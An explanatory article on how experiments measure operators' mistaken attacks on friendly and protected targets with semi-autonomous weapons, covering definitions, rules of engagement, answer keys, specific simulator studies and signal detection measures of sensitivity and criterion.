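# Mistaken attacks on friendly and protected targets by operators of semi-autonomous weapons: how experiments measure them and what causes them

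## Mistaken engagements and the experiments that study them

A mistaken engagement is an attack on a friendly or protected target by an operator who wrongly believed that the rules permitted it. To study how operators of partly automated weapons make these mistakes, researchers show people simulated targets, ask them to choose whether to fire, and count the wrong shots.

In a typical decision, a soldier sits at a screen a few hundred metres from a gun on a motorised mount. Software has found a figure in a second-storey window, drawn a box around it and turned the gun to follow it. The figure is holding something long and thin, and the soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to fire. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay that draws on Ramos's experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a similar figure who might be hanging laundry or getting ready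 to shoot.

The soldier is the operator. The gun, camera and tracking software make up a semi-autonomous weapon, and the orders on when to shoot are the rules of engagement. A person hanging out laundry is a protected target, and if the soldier mistakes the laundry pole for a rifle and fires, that is a mistaken engagement. Holding fire is also an error if the person does have a rifle and is about to use it, and it could get someone on the soldier's side killed.

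### What makes a weapon semi-autonomous

The usual definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which describes a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find and identify possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the munition on its final approach. Homing missiles also count if the crew's procedures make it likely that the selected target is the only one in front of the seeker when it switches on. Because the definition depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, a missile that homes in on the wrong vehicle has failed but is still a semi-autonomous weapon.

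A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not any tank of a given model. A single human decision can still cover several vehicles, and the limits of the group can be unclear. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now attack them individually. If it then hits the wrong vehicle, it is hard to know whether to count that as the operator's error. The remote gun avoids this problem because its operator decides on one figure at a time.

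The same Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, quotes a very similar definition from the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons. People still decide whether and where to launch such a weapon, but nobody looks at the figure in the window, so nobody can misjudge it. Sources disagree about how far such weapons are already in use. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers after AI had identified the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, states that no one had fielded a drone that does the whole job alone. But it later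 states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so part of the disagreement is probably over how complete the autonomy has to be.

A decision aid stops earlier in the process than either kind of weapon. It might list suspicious vehicles for an analyst, who passes the ones that look right to a commander, who orders some other unit to attack. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, although the CSIS analysts want its definition to cover software that selects targets and directs force. The psychology of error is similar for the user of a decision aid and the soldier at the remote gun, since both look at a machine's suggestion and accept or reject it. But people further down the line can still catch a mistake by the user of a decision aid, while the soldier is the last check.

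Operators exercise that check either by approval, where the weapon fires only if the operator consents, or by veto, where it fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who looks away for ten seconds therefore lets an attack proceed under veto but not under approval. The Pentagon classes a weapon that selects its own targets subject to a veto as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one. Academic writers describe the human as "in the loop" under approval and "on the loop" under veto. The same hardware can run either way. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed with an operator on the loop, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack.

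These definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and Senator Gallego warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops (Gallego, 2026). No new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the January 2023 wording still stands.

### Permitted and protected targets

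Rules of engagement are orders stating when and against what a force may fire. They cannot permit what the law of war forbids, and they are often stricter than the law. For instance, the law may allow a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter on sight, while the rules for a particular mission allow it only once the fighter raises a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense requires operators of semi-autonomous weapons to comply with both the rules and the law.

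A protected target is a person or object that the law of war or the rules in force forbid attacking. Protected targets include civilians, medics, schools and soldiers who have surrendered, and military staffs also keep no-strike lists of particular places. Appearance alone does not determine whether a target is protected. According to a national comment printed in a later edition of NATO targeting doctrine, a civilian facility loses its protection if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for a military purpose. Two identical pictures of a school can therefore show a protected target and a permitted one, depending on whether a mortar crew is in the courtyard behind it. Friendly forces are off limits because they are on the operator's own side.

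### What counts as a mistaken engagement

Ramos's own case shows how reasonable such a mistake can seem to the person making it. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. No automation was involved, but Ramos was in a similar position to the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon, because others had found and identified the target and he only had to approve the attack.

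This is a mistaken engagement because the people hit were friendly and the person who consented to the attack believed they were enemy. If either condition were different, it would be a different kind of event. For example, if there really had been a gunman in the window but the round had gone through the window next door and killed a neighbour, that would have been an aiming error. The operator would have judged the target correctly and the weapon or the aim would have been at fault, so better judgment by the operator would not have prevented the death.

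Or suppose the gunman is real, and the commander knows a family is in the next room but orders the shot anyway, having judged the expected harm to them acceptable given the military gain. Lawyers call this incidental harm, or collateral damage. It falls under proportionality, which limits the harm an attacker may cause to civilians while aiming at a military target. Distinction is the separate duty to aim only at military targets. The United States insisted on this separation in a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), on the ground that the duty to minimise collateral damage comes from proportionality. In a mistaken engagement of a civilian, the error occurs earlier, when the operator identifies the target.

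Lastly, the operator may see that the figure is hanging laundry and fire anyway. That is a deliberate unlawful killing, not a mistake. The difference matters greatly in a real investigation but is easy to miss in a simulation, because the computer's log records both as shots at a protected target. A bored participant who shoots everybody will look like a very poor judge of targets unless the experimenter also finds out what the participant believed.

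The nearest official term, the U.S. Department of Defense's "unintended engagement", is broader. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American operations, and it includes harm to civilians, excessive collateral damage and malfunctions. The definition fits mistaken engagements a little awkwardly, because a soldier who mistakes a civilian for an enemy does intend to hit that person. The department's directive seeks to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it explicitly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The same caution applies to anyone counting errors, since an operator who never fires makes no mistaken engagements but is no use as a gunner.

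### Friendly fire, fratricide and "Incorrect Targeting"

The common terms for mistaken attacks cover attacks on friendly forces but not on protected targets. "Friendly fire" is an attack on one's own or allied troops by forces that meant to hit the enemy. "Fratricide", literally the killing of a brother, is the older military word for the same thing, and many NATO forces call it "blue on blue".

On 6 December 2026, chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would stop using "friendly fire" and would use "Incorrect Targeting" for "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). That same day, the military attributed the loss of an F-16 to another American aircraft. The announcement did not mention "fratricide", and nearly all the research so far uses the older terms, so anyone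 searching for studies still needs them.

None of these terms covers civilians. The words "incorrect targeting" could describe an attack on a school that an operator took for a barracks, but the definition limits the term to attacks on American and allied forces. The definition is also too broad, because it sets no condition on what the attacker believed, so a shell that falls short and hits friendly troops seems to qualify. Excluding civilians is a serious problem for experiments, because a soldier operating a remote gun makes the same kind of misjudgment whether the target is an ally or a civilian carrying a laundry pole. A study that counted only attacks on allies would leave out half of its errors.

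### Why researchers use experiments

Real cases are a poor guide to what causes mistaken attacks. They are rare for any one weapon under known conditions, and the records are unreliable. Published estimates of the share of American war casualties caused by friendly fire range from 2 to 25 percent. Investigators also interview people after they have learned whom they shot, and that knowledge distorts their memory of what they saw.

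The most serious problem with an investigation is that it has no comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators collect ten mistaken engagements and find that an automated alert preceded eight of them. If alerts preceded 800 of the 1,000 engagements in the same period, the error rate was 1 percent with or without an alert. If alerts preceded only 200 of them, the rate was 4 percent with an alert and 0.25 percent without. The ten case files would look the same in both scenarios, so they can't show whether mistakes were more common after alerts. Even a higher error rate after alerts would be weak evidence that alerts cause mistakes, since alerts might be more common in confusing places.

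In an experiment, the researcher knows who is in the window, shows the same scene to many people, and randomly chooses who gets the alert. Ramos thinks that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Khowst. To test whether such flags help, a researcher can build a similar ridgeline in a simulator and give the flags to half of the platoon leaders.

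Researchers call this a human-in-the-loop experiment, meaning a simulation in which real people, rather than a computer model of the operator, make the decisions that the study measures. The phrase has a different meaning for weapons, where the human in the loop is the person who must consent before the weapon fires. A human-in-the-loop experiment can therefore study a weapon under veto, whose operator is on the loop. Policy debates add to the confusion. US policy requires "human judgment", but as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, this does not mean that a weapon has a human in the loop.

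### The suspected causes

Experimenters have mostly varied four things.

- Priming is information or experience beforehand that changes what an operator expects or trusts, such as a radio message that gunmen have moved into the building.
- Workload is the demand that tasks and time limits place on the operator's attention, and it rises if the soldier has four windows to watch and a radio to answer.
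- Automation reliability is how often the machine's identification is right, counted separately for false alarms (a civilian marked as hostile) and misses (a gunman left unmarked).
- Wrong AI advice is a recommendation to fire at someone the operator should spare, or to spare someone the operator should fire at.

A machine's reliability and advice can lead to mistaken attacks by making the operator trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An operator with this bias may act on wrong advice, or may miss something because the machine did not flag it, as when a soldier takes the absence of a "friendly" marker as permission to shoot. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right, or better than one's own judgment. It can also kill, as when a soldier tired of the software's false alarms fires at a figure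 it has correctly marked as friendly.

A single mistaken shot taken on a machine's advice does not prove automation bias. Suppose a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases and an operator working alone is right in 80. By always following the machine, the operator makes 5 errors instead of 20, but each of those 5 can look like blind trust when examined on its own. An operator would show bias by following the machine just as readily after its accuracy had dropped to 70 in 100.

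## Setting the answer key, the task and the participants

Before counting an operator's mistakes, an experimenter has to decide whether each target in the simulation is right or wrong to attack. The answer key records these decisions. The same shot can be an error under one key and a success under another, so an error rate means little to a reader who doesn't know the key.

### From written rules to a key

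The US military keeps most of its standing rules of engagement secret, so an experimenter who wants to publish usually has to write a set. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* gives guidance on drafting rules for exercises and war games. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* explains the unclassified American rules, which allow attacks based on status or conduct. Status applies once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, and soldiers may then attack its members without waiting for them to act. The rules on conduct let soldiers fire at anyone who attacks them or shows "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force.

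For the remote gun and the figure in the window, a short invented set of rules might allow the operator to fire at enemy soldiers once they have been identified by uniform or equipment, and at anyone else only if they are attacking or about to attack. It would forbid firing at anyone who is surrendering. The experimenter then writes down what each target truly is, what the operator could see of it before firing, and what the rules permit on that evidence. The entry for the figure in the window might be "civilian; person without uniform holding a long thin object, partly behind a curtain; hold fire".

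The middle entry takes the most work. According to the Army handbook, soldiers judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts "known to U.S. forces at the time". Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service on international crimes, quotes a commentary that likewise bases the standard for an attacker on the information "reasonably available to him at the time". So the key can't rest on what the scene's designer knows. One check is to show recordings of the operator's screen to a few independent judges, with no time limit. If they can't tell the laundry pole from a rifle either, a shot at that figure reveals little about the operator's judgment. The experimenter also has to decide whose knowledge counts, since headquarters may know that a family lives in the building and never tell the gunner.

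Judges are useful for the third entry too. The handbook warns that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and two military lawyers could easily disagree about a man carrying a rifle towards a wall. It seems best to drop such scenes or report them separately.

Participants then have to learn the rules well enough to use them. If they have only read a page of instructions, some of their errors will come from forgetting the rules. The handbook recommends acted scenarios over classroom teaching. In its example, soldiers run a mock checkpoint while role players approach calmly, grow agitated and may eventually start shooting.

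An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by making the rules mechanical. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people labeled objects as hostile or not by following a decision tree, and the tree's result was the correct answer. This leaves no room to dispute the answer key, but participants no longer have to judge intent.

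### Four hard cases

A key based on identity scores each decision only by what the target truly is. A key based on the rules scores it by whether the operator was entitled to fire, given the evidence. Both keys give the same answer for a uniformed enemy who is shooting or a child who is playing, but they can differ on the four targets in the table below, which are scored under the invented rules above.

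| Target | Key based on identity | Key based on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian with a rifle on his shoulder | Wrong to fire if the key separates civilians from soldiers; right if it separates armed from unarmed people | Wrong, unless he is attacking or about to |
| Enemy soldier who has surrendered | Right | Wrong, if the operator could see the surrender |
| Friendly vehicle that the display shows as "unknown" | Wrong | Wrong, because nobody has identified it; permitted if it appears to be attacking |
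| Enemy vehicle that the operator destroys on a guess | Right | Wrong, because the operator skipped the identification |

Many experiments classify a person as a legitimate target if they are armed, which gives the wrong answer for armed civilians. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes nine shoot/no-shoot studies in which shooting an armed suspect was correct and shooting an unarmed one was an error. By that rule, shooting a farmer with a slung rifle would be correct.

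The choice of answer key can change results a good deal. *A Reasonable Officer* (2022) put 122 police officers through a realistic scenario in which a man with a knife threatened only himself and a bystander later quickly drew a phone and pointed it. Nine officers shot only the man with the knife, 20 shot only the bystander, and five shot both, so 34 officers wrongly shot somebody. Under a key that allowed shots at anyone armed, the first nine would not have counted as errors and the total would have been 25. That key would also have hidden the difference between two kinds of error. The officers who shot the man had seen the knife correctly but misjudged whether it justified shooting him, while those who shot the bystander seem to have mistaken the phone for a weapon. Police and soldiers work under different rules, but a remote gunner can make both errors.

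If a farmer with a rifle raises it and aims at a patrol, the rules permit a shot that they forbade a second earlier. Under an answer key that only separates civilians from soldiers, that shot would still count as an error. For any target that can change its behaviour, the key must therefore record when a shot is permitted.

The answer key also needs to record when a soldier surrenders. According to the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross), nobody may attack a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, points out that killing such a person is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. A key based only on identity would count that killing as a success. The recorded time should be when the operator can first perceive the surrender.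 If the gun has a camera but no microphone, the operator cannot hear a shout of "don't shoot", so the key should mark the soldier as a forbidden target only from the moment the raised hands appear on the screen.

The US Army's trials of a robotic gun vehicle called Wingman show how a friendly vehicle could be marked "unknown". *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the vehicle commander had to go through several menus to label a target friendly or hostile, which took a great deal of time. A target might therefore be marked "unknown" only because the commander was busy. A shot at the friendly vehicle is wrong under the identity key because the operator failed to recognise a friend, and under the rules key because the operator failed to identify the target at all. The rules key would also count the same shot at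 an enemy as wrong. If the friendly crew panicked and opened fire on the operator, the rules would permit a shot in self-defence. That shot would still be a mistaken engagement, because the people in the vehicle are friendly, but the operator would have broken no rule.

In the reverse case, a lucky guess, the operator breaks the rule but makes no mistaken engagement. An operator who fires at every unknown vehicle gets a perfect score from an identity key if all the vehicles happen to be hostile, but the same habit will kill friendly troops when they are present. To detect lucky guesses, the experimenter has to record how the operator identified each target, for instance by requiring the operator to zoom in or to name the features that decided the identification. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the public, told participants to sort pictured aircraft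 by three features of the wings and tail, although its key depended only on whose aircraft each one was.

For each shot, a log therefore needs separate entries for whether the target was friendly or protected and whether the operator followed the rules, because a single "correct" column can't record both.

### What each kind of task leaves out

Still images give the experimenter the most control. In *Examining cognition in action*, a 2025 study of soldiers in an augmented-reality trainer, life-size pictures of people appeared for one second each. The hostile people pointed a weapon at the viewer and the others were unarmed. A person in a still image can't lower a rifle or begin to surrender, so a task like this mostly tests whether participants can spot a gun quickly and hold fire when there isn't one.

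The mix of targets also affects the error rate. That drill had 25 pictures to shoot and five to spare, so a single wrong shot raised a soldier's error rate by 20 percentage points. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017) used a similarly lopsided mix, and soldiers fired about 40 percent of the time when they should have held back, whether or not the experimenters had tired them first. The paper attributes the high rate to a failure to hold back in a very repetitive task, so the rate does not measure how often soldiers confuse civilians with enemies.

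Filmed clips can show how a person's behaviour develops over time. *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment* (2014) used 60 live-action films of one to three minutes, and 35 percent of them did not call for deadly force. The films were based on incidents in which people had killed or assaulted police officers, which probably makes the scenes more dangerous than an ordinary shift. At a real checkpoint, soldiers use signs, loudspeakers and laser pointers partly to see how a driver reacts, and the Army handbook treats the reaction as a clue to intent. Participants watching a film can't get this evidence unless someone also filmed a version in which the actor reacts to a warning.

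In first-person shooting simulators, participants physically handle a weapon. *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* (2018) used an Army simulator that surrounds the shooter with five large screens showing a quarry and has a rifle that gives feedback when fired. Pairs of figures appeared for two seconds at a time. Figures with a black pistol were foes, and those with a harmless object or raised hands were friends. The equipment is far more realistic than a picture on a laptop, but participants make almost the same decision, based on whether they see a pistol. For research on mistaken engagements, I expect a plain screen with ambiguous targets to be more useful than a surround simulator with obvious ones.

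Live trials with role players restore the interaction between participant and target. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (2021), 24 participants carrying non-lethal training ammunition each faced an armed attacker, an unarmed aggressive person and an unarmed passive one. All 24 shot the attacker, six shot the aggressive person and two shot the passive one, even though the unarmed role players had instructions to obey every command. One participant shot both unarmed people, so seven of the 24 shot at least one unarmed person. Trials this realistic yield very few decisions per person.

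No participant in these tasks is in mortal danger or has to live with having killed a neighbour. Targets also arrive every few seconds or minutes, while a real operator may watch an empty street for hours and have stopped paying close attention by the time a figure appears. Shooters in a simulator can learn at once what they hit. A real operator may not find out for days, and so has no chance to grow more careful after the first mistake.

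### The shoot/don't-shoot study of 2024

In *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) used the US Marine Corps' indoor shooting simulator, which projects filmed scenes onto a screen and tracks a laser in the rifle. They mainly wanted to know whether heart monitors are useful in this kind of training. Eighteen adults from the community around an Air Force base went through 32 scenes, which lasted about 43 seconds on average. Seven were "don't-shoot" scenes with no hostile person, 21 were "shoot" scenes with an immediate threat, and four were "fluid" scenes in which someone who looked harmless turned hostile.

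Participants shot a non-hostile person in 20.8 percent of the don't-shoot runs, 20.3 percent of the shoot runs and 5.9 percent of the fluid runs. These percentages exclude eight of the 32 scenes, all of them shoot scenes, because they contained only hostile people. That left 13 shoot scenes in which the error was possible. The paper prints the shoot figure as 44 out of 173, but its percentage and its total of 410 runs both imply 44 out of 217. If the researchers had divided by all the shoot runs, the rate would have been about 13 percent, and shoot scenes would have looked safer than don't-shoot scenes.

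The low error rate for fluid scenes is only weak evidence that participants cope well when someone's behaviour changes, because it rests on four errors in 68 runs of four scenes and the answer key may have hidden others. Biggs and colleagues do not state how they scored a shot at someone who had not yet drawn a weapon. If the simulator labelled that person hostile from the start, a participant who fired too early would have been credited with a hit. An answer key that recorded when each person became hostile would settle the question.

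The simulator recorded an error when a round struck a non-hostile person, but the likely cause of such a strike also differs between scenes. A don't-shoot scene had no enemy to aim at, so a strike probably reflects a misjudgment. In a shoot scene, it could also be an aiming error, with a stray round meant for the gunman. If a participant aimed at a bystander and missed, the simulator recorded no error despite the misjudgment. The two rates of about 20 percent may therefore measure somewhat different things.

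Biggs and colleagues made firing the right response in 25 of the 32 scenes to build up a habit of shooting. Each additional non-hostile person in a scene nearly tripled the odds of a wrong shot. Automatic fire did not increase wrong shots, although earlier work on a simpler gaming platform had found that it did. The researchers suspect that the simulators explain the difference, because hostile and non-hostile figures overlapped less on the Marine Corps screen. Because the results depend so much on scene layout and the participants were community volunteers, the 20 percent error rate is not a reliable estimate for soldiers. The study is better evidence about how scene design produces errors. Heart rates rose about 13 beats a minute above the standing baseline, which gives a rough idea of how much stress a simulator creates.

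### Civilians and cadets as drone pilots

Researchers often recruit students because trained operators are scarce. *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) tested civilian students and US Air Force Academy cadets in a drone simulator built from a video game. In the military version, the participant flew to a location and a missile launched at five suspected terrorists. A message then announced that the five were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to redirect the missile, which would kill one other person, or do nothing and let the five die. That person was, in successive missions, a fellow soldier, a commander and a member of the participant's family.

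Most civilians and most cadets sacrificed the fellow soldier to save the five, and fewer did so as the one person became more important to them. There were very few significant differences between the two groups.

This is weak support for using students to study mistaken engagements, because the participants never decided whether the target was legitimate and never launched the weapon. The identification error and its correction were already written into the script, so the experiment measured what people will sacrifice once they know the truth. Cadets had no chance to use any training in recognising vehicles or applying rules of engagement. They also averaged about 20 years old and were still at the academy, so the comparison provides little evidence about experienced drone crews.

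Only 22 cadets took part in the military version, too few to rule out a modest difference between them and the civilians. The civilians sat in a booth with a 60-inch monitor while the cadets used a flight simulator with an 80-inch one, so the groups differed in equipment as well as background. Because the missile carried on unless the participant pressed a button, the log doesn't show whether a participant who didn't press it chose to spare the one person or froze. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that tying one choice to action and the other to inaction limits what they can conclude. A study of vetoes would have the same problem, but could reduce it by giving the operator a second button that means "let it continue".

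### Remote guns in trained crews

A soldier operating a remote gun normally belongs to a team, and two sets of US trials studied the weapon in that setting. *Simulation to Assess an Unmanned System's Effect on Team Performance* (Ortiz, Barber and colleagues, 2009) reports trials with 144 soldiers in 36 four-person fire teams. Each team fought simulated attackers first with its machine gunner in the room, then with the gunner next door, controlling a motorised gun through a camera and joystick. The gunner could talk to the team leader by radio. The number of attackers destroyed did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

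Every target in those scenarios was an attacker. A gunner who fired at anything that moved could have earned an excellent score without breaking any rule, so the trials contain no information about mistaken engagements. This limitation came from the choice of scenarios, since the simulator also offered training in telling targets apart. Adding a few retreating friendly soldiers to the quarry would have made the same set-up a test of judgment.

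The result is uncertain even as a finding about firepower. The remote gun was always tested second, so practice could have hidden a real disadvantage, and the riflemen could have made up for a slower gunner. Ortiz and colleagues also wonder whether the reaction that matters can be seen in a safe room. They report that the Army withdrew three armed robots in Iraq in 2007, before the robots had fired a shot, after soldiers noticed the guns moving without a command.

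The Wingman trials, at Fort Benning in October 2018, moved from a simulator to a real range. One crew of soldiers and one of Marines controlled an armed robotic vehicle from a second vehicle. The commander authorised each attack and the gunner pulled the trigger, an arrangement close to the approval process described in many policies. In the simulator, software could swing the gun towards a target automatically. That feature was off on the real vehicle, so the gunners had to aim by hand, with different controls from those they had practised on. Simulator results on how crews handle automatic aiming would therefore not have applied on the range.

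Each run had seven engagements worth up to 100 points apiece. On the last day the soldiers scored 677 in a run without ammunition and 563 with live rounds, while the Marines scored 579 and 327. Weapon faults, and not only nerves, may explain the lower live-fire scores. Schaefer and colleagues list several faults during the live runs: the gun jumped while the gunner was pulling the trigger, fired too high, and once kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch. In a study of mistaken engagements, that last fault could lead to a bystander being shot when nobody had decided to shoot them, so the log should record trigger presses separately from rounds fired.

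Crews earned points for hits, speed and communication. The scores do not count attacks on friendly targets, but they are still informative about the participants. The Marines had all deployed to combat, but the soldiers, who had already qualified on the same kind of gunnery test, outscored them in every comparable run. The soldiers also improved from 519 points in their first run without ammunition to 683 in their third. With only one crew of each kind, these results prove little, but they suggest that familiarity with the test can matter as much as general military experience, and that an experiment confined to the first day would mostly have measured people learning the controls.

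### A checklist for the set-up

- Does the paper give the rules that participants received, and did they practise until they could apply them?
- Does the key state what the operator could see at the moment of each shot, and did independent judges check it?
- Are there armed people whom the operator must spare, and enemies who surrender?
- In how many runs was a wrong shot possible, and what share of the targets was hostile?
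- Does the log separate the decision to fire from stray rounds and malfunctions?
- Could the operator wait, zoom in, ask a teammate or give a warning, as a real one could?
- Do the participants resemble the people to whom the authors apply the result, and did every group use the same equipment?
- If each person worked under two conditions, did the order vary?

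## Counting errors and computing rates

Once the targets are sorted using the answer key, each operator decision has one of four outcomes. In the table below, "forbidden targets" means both friendly and protected targets.

| | Operator attacks | Operator holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target | Hit | Miss |
| Forbidden target | False engagement | Correct restraint |

A hit is a decision to attack an enemy, even if the round doesn't strike the target, and a miss is a decision not to attack one. "False engagement" is slightly broader than "mistaken engagement" because it also covers deliberate shots at forbidden targets.

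### Three rates from the same counts

Suppose two operators of the remote gun each see 40 enemies and 160 forbidden targets. Operator A attacks 36 enemies and 8 forbidden targets, and Operator B attacks 39 enemies and 24 forbidden targets.

| Rate | Question | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (hits divided by all permitted targets) | How likely is the operator to attack an enemy who appears? | 36/40 = 0.90 | 39/40 = 0.975 |
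| False engagement rate (false engagements divided by all forbidden targets) | How likely is the operator to attack a civilian or friendly soldier who appears? | 8/160 = 0.05 | 24/160 = 0.15 |
| Share of attacks that were wrong (false engagements divided by all attacks) | Given that the operator attacked, how likely is it that the target was forbidden? | 8/44 = 0.18 | 24/63 = 0.38 |

The hit rate matters most to a commander who wants the gun to protect a base, but the false engagement rate matters more to a family living across the street. Investigators of real incidents can usually calculate only the share of attacks that were wrong, because their files rarely include the people an operator looked at and left alone. That share isn't comparable to a false engagement rate from a simulator. All three rates cover only the targets that reach the operator, so they leave out any errors the software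 made earlier.

Some papers report only the percentage of correct decisions, which is 94% for A and 87.5% for B. An operator who never fired would score 80%. The percentage does not show which kind of error an operator makes.

### Sensitivity and criterion

B's false engagement rate is three times A's. B might be worse at telling a rifle from a laundry pole, or might tell them apart just as well but fire on weaker evidence. A sharper camera would help with the first problem, and stricter orders would help with the second. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, can separate the two explanations.

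The theory assumes that the operator forms an impression of how hostile each target looks. Enemies look more hostile on average, but impressions vary, so a civilian with a laundry pole sometimes looks more hostile than a gunman behind a curtain. The operator fires whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. In this model, an operator who fires at the civilian does so because the pole looked like a rifle at that moment. Errors are therefore not random guesses, as Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory*.

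In the simplest version, the impressions from forbidden targets form one bell curve and those from enemies form another of the same width. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point halfway between the peaks to the operator's threshold. Nobody can observe the impressions, but the hit rate and the false engagement rate are enough to calculate both distances:

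d' = z(hit rate) − z(false engagement rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false engagement rate)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The proportion is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of that position. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.645. In Excel, the function is called NORMSINV.

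The formulas come from the positions of the two curves and the threshold. If the peak of the forbidden curve is at 0, operator A's threshold must be at 1.645, because A attacks 5 percent of forbidden targets and so 5 percent of that curve lies above the threshold. A attacks 90 percent of enemies, so the peak of the enemy curve must be 1.282 above the threshold, at about 2.93, which is A's d'. The halfway point between the peaks is 1.46, and A's threshold is 0.18 above it, so c is 0.18.

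The same steps for B give a d' of about 3.00 and a c of about −0.46. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to fire, and a negative c means the operator is ready to fire. A and B are about equally good at telling enemies from forbidden targets, but B makes three times as many mistaken engagements because B is readier to fire. With A's criterion, B would attack about 7 forbidden targets instead of 24, and about 36 enemies instead of 39.

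*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) notes that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. Readers therefore need to check which convention a paper follows.

An estimate of d' is also less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. If B had missed two enemies instead of one, B's d' would have been 2.68. The calculation also assumes that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they aren't, d' will change with an operator's readiness to fire, which it is supposed to exclude. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, researchers can test these assumptions with confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no decisions. Participants might rate each target from 1 ("certainly forbidden") to 6 ("certainly enemy"). The analyst then treats each step on the scale as a different threshold, calculates the two rates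 at each one, and plots their z values against each other. If the curves have equal widths, the points should fall near a line with a slope of 1.

### When enemies are rare

If A and B keep the same hit and false engagement rates but see the 40 enemies among 1,600 forbidden targets, A still attacks 36 enemies but also attacks 80 forbidden targets, so 69 percent of A's attacks are wrong, up from 18 percent. B attacks 39 enemies and 240 forbidden targets, so 86 percent of B's attacks are wrong. Both operators' d' and c are unchanged. An operator who never fired would make 97.6 percent of decisions correctly, more than A's 94.9 percent.

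A weapon crew can therefore do well in a test with many enemy targets and still attack mostly the wrong targets in the field. The ratio of friendly to enemy targets can be much higher than in this example. Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq in 2003 faced thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

In practice the rates would probably change, because people adjust to what they usually see. In *You shall not pass* (2020), an experiment on spotting fake identity cards, the share of fakes had no detectable effect on d' but shifted the criterion. People who saw few fakes apparently became readier to accept a card as genuine. By analogy, an operator who seldom meets an enemy may become slower to fire, and one who trains in a simulator full of enemies may become quicker. An experimenter who wants to apply results to settings where enemies are rare should test at least one mix with few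 enemies.

### The Canadian study of uncertain target features

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, tested what happens when friends and enemies start to resemble each other. The participants were staff of a Canadian defence laboratory, students working there and people recruited from local universities. Each played a stationary infantryman in a modified video game, aiming with a mouse as figures crossed the view one at a time. Friends normally wore green Canadian camouflage, carried a C7 rifle and moved away from the participant, while enemies wore olive, carried an AK-47 and moved closer. The fourth clue was whether a figure paused, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which side paused.

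The experiment had ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In the first and last blocks, every figure had the normal features of its side. In each of the other eight, two figures from one side had one feature of the other side, such as two friends in the enemy's olive uniforms. A shot that landed within about a metre of a figure counted as an attack, so a decision to fire was counted even if the shot narrowly missed.

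Hit rates stayed above 80 percent in every block but varied between blocks by more than chance would easily explain (F(9,207) = 4.38, p < 0.01, where F compares variation between blocks with random variation). False engagement rates ranged from about 15 to 25 percent, a spread that chance could explain (F(9,207) = 1.39). When two enemies wore the friendly uniform or carried the friendly rifle, participants attacked fewer enemies than in the final block, but the difference from the first block was not statistically significant.

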